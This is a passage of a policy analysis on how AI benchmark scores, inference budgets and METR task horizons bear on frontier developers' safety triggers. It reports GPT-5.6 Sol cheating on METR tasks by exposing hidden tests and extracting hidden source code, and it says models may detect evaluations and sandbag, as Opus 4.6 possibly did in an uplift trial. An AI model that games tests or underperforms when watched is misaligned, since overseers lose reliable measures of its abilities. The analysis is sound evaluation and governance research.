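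In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended this work beyond hacking. They ran six models on tests of software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. Each model could summarise its earlier work when its memory filled up and submit up to 999 answers. They kept these methods simple so that the results would show a lower bound on what a determined user could achieve.

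Scores on FrontierMath, TerminalBench (a command-line test) and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard expert questions) kept rising well past the usual computing budgets. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

Newer models usually gained more from a large token budget than older ones did. If a trigger keeps the same token cap for years, published scores may therefore understate what models can do by a larger margin with each generation, which would make the trigger less strict even if its wording stays the same.

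A small token budget also shortens the measured task horizon. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time the task would take a person, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. A small budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is rough because the longest task in the set AISI describes takes 12 hours. The larger budget also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, so the measured speed of progress depends partly on the budget.

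Large budgets can exaggerate ability too. In half of their runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was right and let it try again if it was wrong. That is fair for hacking, where an attacker can usually tell whether the attack has worked, but less fair for a plan to grow a pathogen, because a novice may not find out what went wrong until weeks later, if at all. This feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. The study also used only 12 FrontierMath problems, and AISI notes that some results from METR suggest the gains may not hold for all software tasks.

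### Retesting and safety margins

A developer cannot foresee every improvement, so it needs to retest its models and keep a safety margin. According to the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic's first policy required a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and also every three months. A rewrite in October 2024 extended the three-month interval to six months. The post criticizes Anthropic for now promising only to check "routinely" whether a new test is due, which is weaker than promising a test at least every six months.

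Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) explains the two conditions. Effective compute is similar to the compute-equivalent gain, but Anthropic measured it on the model before later refinements, which it had no good way to measure. It therefore tracked refinements by time, and required a full assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning, prompts and tools had accumulated. METR's template combines the same fourfold and six-month limits, and cites Davidson and colleagues on the improvements the six-month limit is meant to catch.

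A simple inequality shows what a safety margin has to cover:

$$M \ge g \times e$$

$M$ is the factor by which the tested model's effective compute would have to grow to reach the dangerous level. $g$ is the factor by which effective compute grows before the next test, and $e$ is the factor gained from improvements that the test left out. Anthropic's 2023 policy aimed for an $M$ of 6 and allowed a $g$ of 4, which left room for an $e$ of 1.5. Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed gave a factor of more than 5.

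This comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because its testers would already have used many of the methods in the survey, and $e$ covers only what they left out. But it shows how much the margin depends on good elicitation, since missing even one major improvement would eliminate the margin.

AISI had estimated that task horizons in hacking, measured with the small budget, doubled every 4.7 months. The larger budget raised the horizon from 2 hours to 14, which is 2.8 doublings. At that rate, a tester who used only the small budget would be about 13 months behind, more than twice the six-month interval between tests. The newest models have improved faster than this trend, so the lag may be shorter, but a tester cannot make up for an inadequate budget just by repeating the same test every six months.

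The 2025 policy took some of this into account. Anthropic promised to test versions of its models without the safety training that makes them refuse, and to forecast informally how much results would improve before the next round of testing. It also allowed for the possibility that a model would be stolen or fine-tuned in the months after testing, but admitted that these effects were very hard to estimate. If a model was only just below a threshold, the responsible officer could allow less than the usual fourfold growth before the safeguards were ready.

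The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July relies more on a regular schedule and on judgement. Between its regular Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The policy does not define that phrase by a multiple of compute. This makes it easier to apply to improvements that do not come from training compute. But outsiders could have argued about whether a model had passed a fourfold limit, and they have much less to work with here.

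Even thorough retesting may miss an ability, because models may detect that they are being tested and perform differently. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility in the same policy.

### Developers' figures and other people's

A developer's published score can differ from an independent one for any of these reasons. The table compares figures for the same model on the same test.

| Model and test | Developer's figure | Other figure | Main difference |
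|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on FrontierMath, 2024–25 | Over 25% | About 10% (Epoch AI) | More computing, and probably a different version of o3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, July 2026 | 38.3% | 13.3% (official harness) | Memory settings |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 | 99.9% | 62.7% (Standard harness) | Harness; ARC Prize measured both |
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4, September 2026 | 98% | 97.6% (量子位) | Rounding |

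All of these models come from OpenAI, so the table can't show whether other developers are more or less careful. The two figures in the last row agree, as expected if they come from the same run. OpenAI used the higher ARC-AGI-3 figure in its launch announcement for Astra and said the model had saturated the test.

The gap between o3's reported scores is the oldest and caused the most argument. OpenAI presented the model in December 2024. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that the company could get over 25% on FrontierMath "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to a report carried by BusinessGhana, while every model then on offer scored under 2%. OpenAI released o3 to the public the following April, and it scored about 10% in Epoch AI's own test, lower than the company had initially implied (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*).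 The version that scored over 25% probably had more computing power than the one people could buy.

Chen did mention the extra computing, so this was partly an honest difference in set-up, but customers could not buy the set-up he described. Meta went further in April 2025, when it advertised a high rank for Llama 4 on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. It had earned that rank with a version tuned for conversation that differed from the one it released.

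The press made the worst comparison involving Astra. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

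Honest reporting gives readers enough detail to explain a gap between scores and uses the same set-up for every model compared. Reporting becomes selective when a company tries several set-ups or versions and shows only the best, or compares its own best result with a rival's ordinary one. Readers usually can't tell how many results a company left out. Companies also look harder for faults when they dislike a score. OpenAI investigated the ARC-AGI-3 harness because GPT-5.6 Sol had done surprisingly badly, and it found a real problem. A surprisingly good score would probably not have led to the same search.

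Honest differences in how a model is run can make it unclear whether a trigger has been met. If a commitment had taken effect at 20% on FrontierMath, o3 would have triggered it in December 2024 by OpenAI's figure, but would have been well below the threshold in April 2025 by Epoch AI's. The developer's higher figure may be the better one for safety purposes, since it is closer to what the model can do when someone spends heavily on it. But that is true only if an attacker could reach the version that produced the figure, whether it is on sale or on the company's servers.

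### Who pays for the tests

Not all the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's problems knew that OpenAI was funding the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the funding became known only when OpenAI announced its record. According to a post that The Decoder describes, most contributors believed their work would stay private and only Epoch AI would use it. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the organisation should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership.

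OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced the o3 result, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them. When Epoch AI tested o3 itself, it published a score less than half as high as the one from OpenAI, its funder. This is fairly good evidence that the funding did not lead Epoch AI to inflate the score. A commitment that could halt a company's work would still need a firmer safeguard than a verbal promise, because far more would depend on the score.

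ARC Prize also has close relations with developers. OpenAI's announcement of Astra quotes the foundation's Greg Kamradt calling the model a major leap. But the foundation also published the much less flattering score of 62.7%.

Independent tests of this kind are expensive. The twelve Astra runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $360,000 in total. Hacking tasks are much cheaper, and at $10 a run, five attempts at each of AISI's 71 smaller tasks would cost about $3,600 per model. If a commitment relied on expensive tests, someone would have to fund them for years, and developers are the obvious source.

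Anthropic's 2026 policy sets independence rules for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and it should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for revenue. Its reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic. These rules are sensible and could apply equally well to anyone who runs a benchmark used as a trigger.

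The policy requires such a review only when a report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of its governance structure, can also request one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, finds that the new reports are valuable for transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting. When METR studied Anthropic's pace of progress, Anthropic gave it more access than most outsiders get, but outsiders can do this kind of work only when a company invites them.

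### Late results and unreleased models

About four months passed between OpenAI's announcement of the o3 score and Epoch AI's test. Epoch AI published its result within days of the public release, so most of the delay came from waiting for access. ARC Prize, by contrast, had its Astra results ready on launch day.

Other models go longer without a score. When Astra came out, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that Claude Fable 5 still had no published result on ARC-AGI-3, although it had been on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard since June. A trigger based on ARC-AGI-3 would have had no official score for one of the leading models all summer. By the rough estimates for that test, a leading score rises from 10% to 50% in about two months, so a three-month delay could use up all the warning the test gives. A commitment would also have to specify whether a missing score counts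 as a low one.

By the time a result appears, the developer may also have a better version. Anthropic gave AISI two versions of Claude Mythos Preview. The newer one became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, but AISI had based its initial report on the older one. In that report, AISI noted that the model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. Someone relying on the report would have underestimated Mythos Preview both because the version was older and because the token limit was too low.

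Public scores mostly leave out models that companies haven't released. This matters little for some dangers, such as misuse by the public, because outsiders can't use those models. But thieves can steal an unreleased model's weights, and a company can use the model to speed up its own AI research. A score published at release comes too late to trigger a commitment about either danger.

Anthropic's policy covers part of this gap. Its Risk Reports must include an internal model if Anthropic decides the model could pose significantly greater risks of automated research or serious misalignment than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this applies to any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses such risks. A slow decision therefore delays the analysis without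 breaking the rule.

A company could also run a public benchmark on its unreleased models and publish the scores. Readers would see results earlier, but they would again have to trust the company's set-up, and nobody outside the company could repeat the test until the models were released.

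## How is a task horizon measured, and how precisely can it be read?

A task horizon expresses a model's ability in hours of skilled human work, which is easier to picture than a percentage on an unfamiliar test. Researchers estimate it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. For the leading models of 2026, a wide range of curves fits the data, so it can be hard to tell whether a model has reached a threshold such as 16 hours.

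### From tasks to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the method, starts from 170 tasks in three collections. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script from a list of file names. Ninety-seven come from HCAST, a set of software, machine learning and security tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. The other seven are research-engineering problems from RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours. A nine-minute task might be to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A program scores every task.

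Researchers then time people doing the tasks. Most of these people were contractors, with about five years' experience on average, who earned bonuses for succeeding and for being quick. The paper uses over 800 attempts, which took a total of 2,529 hours. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For example, times of one hour and four hours give two hours instead of two and a half. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable times.

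Each model then attempts every task about eight times, in a simple harness that lets it run Python and shell commands. Each run counts as a success or a failure. On tasks with a graded score, a run succeeds if it reaches a standard based on human performance.

The fourth step fits a logistic curve to the results, one curve per model:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the task's length in human time, $p$ is the chance that the model completes it, $h$ is the length at which that chance is 50%, and $\beta$ is how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. Exam designers use the same S-curve, but with an estimated difficulty in place of the logarithm of human time. The fitted $h$ and $\beta$ are the values that make the observed results most likely. Each task in a family of $n$ similar tasks gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so that a group of nearly identical crossword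 puzzles cannot dominate the fit.

Solving the equation for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate $p$:

$$H_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is simply $h$. At 80% the bracket is 1/4.

The final step estimates the uncertainty by resampling. A computer draws task families at random, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the published interval. The interval therefore reflects how much the horizon might have changed with a different draw of similar tasks. It does not account for errors in the human times or the possibility that the logistic curve has the wrong shape.

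### One model, several horizons

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. These two values determine the whole curve. The ratio between them is 719 minutes to 70, or about 10.3, so

$$4^{1/\beta} = 10.3, \qquad \frac{1}{\beta} = \frac{\ln 10.3}{\ln 4} \approx 1.68$$

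$$H_{90} = \frac{719}{9^{1.68}} \approx 18 \text{ minutes}$$

The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

| Success rate | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 19 seconds |

A drafter should not rely on the last two rows. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* warns that there is too little data to measure horizons confidently at very high success rates, where a few broken tasks could change the result completely.

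The curve is very shallow. It predicts that Opus 4.6 succeeds on 56% of eight-hour tasks and 46% of 16-hour tasks. If the model's success rates had been about four percentage points higher, the 50% horizon would have been 16 hours instead of 12. The task set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so succeeding or failing on one of them changes the average success rate for that group by about three percentage points, before any weighting.

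Failures on easy tasks can raise a model's measured 50% horizon. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so occasional failures there flatten the fitted curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The change lowered the 50% horizon to 9 hours but almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over 2 hours. A developer could therefore move a model away from a trigger based on the 50% horizon by making it more reliable on very short tasks.

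*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers an alternative to the logistic curve, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a person, so its success rate falls exponentially with task length. Under that assumption, the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 90% horizon is about 15% of it. A model with Opus 4.6's 50% horizon would then have a 90% horizon of 1 hour 49 minutes, six times the value from the logistic fit. When METR fitted a range of reasonable curves to Opus 4.6's results, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

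### How fast horizons have grown

A line fitted to the logarithm of the horizons against the models' release dates gives a doubling time. Published doubling times depend on the period and the task set. The last column uses the interval Lee reported for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, which spans 3.7 doublings.

| Task set and period | Doubling time (95% interval) | Progress spanned by the interval for Opus 4.6 |
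|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (166–240) | 25 months |
| Original tasks with later models, since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 24 months |
| Original tasks, since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 20 months |
| Original tasks, since 2024 | 109 days | 13 months |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 16 months |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 11 months |

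A common summary in 2026 is that horizons double every four months, which makes the interval worth about 15 months of progress.

The trend is better established than any single model's horizon. Some tasks are unusually easy or hard for all models, so the choice of tasks can shift every horizon in the same direction without changing the slope much. The slope also matters more for planning. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* projected a horizon of one working month after 4.8 years. That would take 0.6 years longer if o1's true horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years longer if horizons took twice as long to double.

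But the slope still depends on the tasks. When the researchers applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for 2024 models. They suspect that SWE-bench Verified's annotators underestimated how long its easiest tasks take, which would make weak models' horizons look too short and later growth look too fast.

### A line at 16 hours

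Suppose a developer had promised to act when a released model reached a 50% horizon of 16 hours. Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, was 0.42 doublings below that threshold. With a doubling time of four months, the developer would have expected to reach it in less than two months.

The interval, from 5 to 66 hours, leaves the date when models cross 16 hours uncertain by more than a year. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 66 hours, models had passed 16 hours about eight months before its release in February 2026, but if it was 5 hours, they would get there about seven months after. A developer that looked only at the central estimate would miss this uncertainty and plan to the nearest month.

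Careful drafting could remove part of this uncertainty. METR points out that its intervals cover the choice of tasks as well as the variation between runs, so they overstate how much a result would change if somebody repeated the same test. If a commitment named the task set, the harness and the analysis code, testers could reproduce the result fairly closely and agree on whether a model had crossed the threshold. They still wouldn't know whether the model could complete half of all similar 16-hour tasks, which is presumably what the developer cared about when it chose 16 hours.

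On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Nobody could confidently tell a model with a 20-hour horizon from one at 12 or 40 hours. Researchers who use the data have to allow for this. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, follows METR's notice and leaves models above 16 hours out of its trend.

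By the end of 2025, the leading models had passed the levels at which the measure was most precise. A four-hour threshold, for example, would have been much easier to check because many tasks lie on either side of it, but these models had already passed it.

### Two revisions in three months

In January 2026, METR replaced its original task set with Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total to 228, and changed the definition or human completion time of another 53. Many of the removed or changed tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that a model could exploit.

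| Model | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 1 hour 34 minutes | 2 hours 1 minute | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes | +11% |

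GPT-5 would have crossed a three-hour trigger in January 2026, five months after its release, because the tests had changed. The same change would have put Opus 4.5 back under a 16-hour trigger for a developer that used the upper limit of the interval, which fell from 21 hours on the original tasks to 12 on the new ones.

The new set doubled the number of long tasks and narrowed the intervals. METR also changed the software that runs the tests. On the original tasks, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured horizon from 122 to 164 minutes and lowered o3's from 94 to 78. METR considers the software change a small part of the overall revision, although GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software.

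The second revision corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure, a penalty on steep curves that made every curve slightly too flat. For strong models, this lengthened the 50% horizon and shortened the 80% horizon. On 3 March 2026, METR in effect removed the penalty, and the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. A model that the old method put at 17 hours could therefore have dropped to under 14, back below a 16-hour threshold. A company that had already halted work because the model crossed that threshold would have had to decide whether the trigger still counted.

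Neither revision was unreasonable, and few developers would want to stay bound to a known error. But a commitment needs a rule, set in advance, for handling revisions. Otherwise the company will decide whether to accept a new estimate after seeing whether it crosses the threshold.

### Few long tasks, and fewer timed ones

Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had human completion times for only five of them and estimated the rest. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, so there is little data to show at what task length a very strong model's success rate should fall. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR called the task set "nearly saturated".

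Human completion times are expensive to collect. Timing four people on each of the 31 long tasks would take at least 992 hours of skilled work even if everybody succeeded, and people often fail the longer tasks more than half the time. In a forum discussion of *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's researchers said that the team had made roughly the fewest tasks it could while still getting acceptable error bars. That was sensible for a paper about a six-year trend, but a trigger requires more precision because it depends on a single model's horizon.

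The available task times are rough. METR estimates that four in five individual human attempts are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and four in five of its own estimates are within a factor of 4. The tasks measured as longest are likely to be ones whose length was overestimated, so this noise probably makes the horizons of the best models too long. One rough correction lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The size of the reduction is very uncertain, and according to the post, it could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

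An opposite bias arises because task lengths come only from people who succeeded, and they tend to be faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* notes that it may therefore underestimate the length of some long tasks. If so, models' horizons are longer than reported. Nobody has measured both biases well enough to say which is larger.

Because there are so few long tasks, a few results can change a model's horizon substantially. About 15% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 are public. When METR excluded them, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few RE-Bench tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic said it had not trained on these tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does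 well on similar optimisation tasks elsewhere, so the scores may well be genuine.

The forum post *How to game the METR plot* had raised a similar concern about the original set. It counted only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that contained the horizons of the leading models of 2025, and noted that the tasks' topics were public. A developer could train on similar problems and raise its models' horizons, perhaps without meaning to. The comparison with private tasks is some reassurance about most models, but it would not detect training on the topics of the private tasks.

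### How cheating changes the result

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much a single scoring rule can change a measured horizon. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran OpenAI's model on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In some runs, the model's intermediate submission contained hidden code that revealed the task's secret tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

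| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Central estimate against a 16-hour line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | Below |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | Above |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | | Far above |

The lowest and highest central estimates are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at a four-month doubling time. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, far beyond the 30 hours of the longest task. The interval is this wide because discarding the runs leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

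METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably makes the horizon too short, because the model might have completed some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success probably makes the horizon too long, because finding a bug in a test program is often much easier than doing the work itself. The prompts and the exact wording of the instructions may also affect how often a model cheats, so a different harness could have produced different figures.

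Under the standard method, a model that cheats more gets a shorter horizon and is less likely to trigger a commitment, although a tendency to cheat is not a good reason for fewer safeguards. Drafters could require testers to publish both the lowest and highest horizon estimates, and could apply the safeguard whenever the threshold falls between them. This rule would have triggered a 16-hour commitment for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though METR judged that its general ability was not significantly beyond that of other leading models.

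It reached this judgement from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, some of which OpenAI had shared privately. It concluded on the same basis that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement. The conclusion may well be right, but the task horizon, which was the public measure, contributed almost nothing to the decision.

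### Is a 50% chance the right bar?

Critics often object to the 50% horizon because nobody would employ a person who failed half the time. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones, for which human times are hard to measure. It says the result would also depend heavily on a few broken tasks. It adds that horizons at 50% and 80% have followed very similar trends. In the 2025 paper, the doubling time was 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%.

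Parallel trends in the 50% and 80% horizons justify using the 50% horizon to study how fast horizons grow, but a trigger set at a fixed horizon length also requires the ratio between the two to stay stable. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, they were more than 10 times shorter. Part of this widening may occur because failures on short tasks flatten the fitted curve. In the hypothetical version of Opus 4.6 that never failed a short task, the ratio fell to a little over 4.

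A model with a 50% success rate may be more dangerous if its user can try again, but retrying helps only so much because repeated attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. According to METR, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying could therefore raise its success rate from about a half to perhaps two-thirds. If the attempts were independent, five tries at 50% each would give a 97% chance of at least one success.

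In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) also found that, across 26 models, all of a model's runs on a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. So a 50% horizon mostly describes which tasks a model can do and only partly how reliably it does them. This makes 50% a more reasonable bar for dangers that require only one success than for work that must go right every time.

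### Does an hour mean the same thing everywhere on the scale?

Nguyen and Fithian also tested the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. They allowed the relation between time and difficulty to be curved, and their curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than the standard method on all 12 measures they tried. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises with length. A model therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

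The human times may help explain this. The 2025 paper reports, from recordings of 50 attempts, that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. Much of the difference between a 5-minute and a 15-minute task may therefore have little to do with how hard the work is.

The flat stretch matters most for models from around the time of GPT-4, and by 2026 the leading models were well past it. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They worry that tasks beyond 30 hours may also have flat or steep stretches, which nobody can know until those tasks are built. A developer that sets its trigger at 40 hours because this is "one more doubling or so" assumes that the scale continues as before.

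### Whose hours, and what kind of work?

The people who were timed were skilled but new to the material. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found, in a small experiment with real problems from its own code, that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. If the same ratios held for the longer tasks, a 12-hour horizon in contractor time would be between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes for a maintainer. The gap is probably smaller for tasks in the main set, because they need less background knowledge than those fixes did.

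METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could complete in two hours, and acknowledges that its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take in an ordinary job. A commitment about a model that can replace a company's own researchers would need to allow for this, since those researchers know their code well.

People do worse on the test than its time units suggest. Using the same method, the researchers calculated a horizon of about 1.5 hours for the human contractors, who could work for up to eight. They consider this figure artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to guess or to give up early on hard tasks and move on, and because some lacked the right expertise. Even so, a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model matches a person who has 12 hours, because the task times come only from people who finished, while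 the model's success rate includes all its failures.

The tasks are also almost entirely in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has tried other fields and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In video understanding, as Nguyen and Fithian note, METR found that task length hardly predicted whether a model would succeed, so a horizon has little meaning in that field. A 16-hour threshold on the published chart is therefore a threshold for software work, and a drafter who wanted one for biology would have to collect and time new tasks.

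METR states most of these limits on its own website. In January 2026, one of the main researchers behind the method wrote in a post for METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions the evidence does not fully support. METR's replies are a convincing defence of the horizon as a research tool, but they are less useful to someone who wants to attach a legal or commercial penalty to a single value.

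### Longer tasks in November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that they are getting harder to measure. The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still growing exponentially.

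Models did worse where the work called for judgement. In one task, they had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, they did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

Longer tasks address the most obvious fault of Time Horizon 1.1, which is that leading models had reached the upper end of its range of task lengths, but they make its other faults harder to avoid. Having four people do each of thirty 40-hour tasks would take 4,800 hours of human work, almost twice the total behind the 2025 paper. Testers who estimate the times instead must accept errors that are often as large as a factor of 4, or two doublings. Where success depends on expert judgement, outsiders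 can no longer check a result by running a scoring program.

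## Does a higher score or longer horizon mean more danger?

In mid-2025, leading AI models outscored expert virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. That summer, novices working in a real laboratory with models of the same generation were no more likely to finish the main steps of making a virus than novices with only the internet.

A commitment based on a test score relies on two links. The first runs from the score to real ability, meaning what a model can do outside the test or what a person can do with its help. The second runs from that ability to harm. For harm from misuse, Anterola and colleagues write the amount to expect in a year from one type of attack as

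$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $h$ is the harm a success does. A capability test tells us at best about $P$. AI could also raise $N$ by making attacks cheap enough for more people to try.

Two models with identical scores can pose very different dangers, because harm also depends on who can use them. Anterola and colleagues multiply the result by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers. The factor is lower if the developer vets its users and can be higher if anyone can download the weights.

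### Virology scores and a laboratory trial

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) tests practical knowledge of laboratory methods and of what to do when an experiment fails, but excludes explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its model, describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge and not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. Beam's score covers only the 107 text questions out of 279, so it is not comparable with a score on the full test.

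Experts score about 22% on the VCT, according to Anterola and colleagues. The table lists models' approximate scores alongside developers' findings on how much the models help people.

| Model | VCT score | Developer's finding on help to users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 35% | Participants' protocols scored 1.82 times as high with the model |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 41% | No comparable trial listed |
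| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 38% | 1.97 times as high |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 42% | Slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, with more critical errors |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 52% | "Modest" help |

Anthropic had already set its warning level at 2 times, and Opus 4.5 fell just short of it. The next model, Opus 4.6, scored higher on the VCT but seemed to help people less. These trials were small and reported without margins of error, so the drop may be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have detected that it was being tested and given less help than it could.

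The best evidence on novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. Half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other half had the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

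The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, although a difference that size could be chance. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group reached the step.

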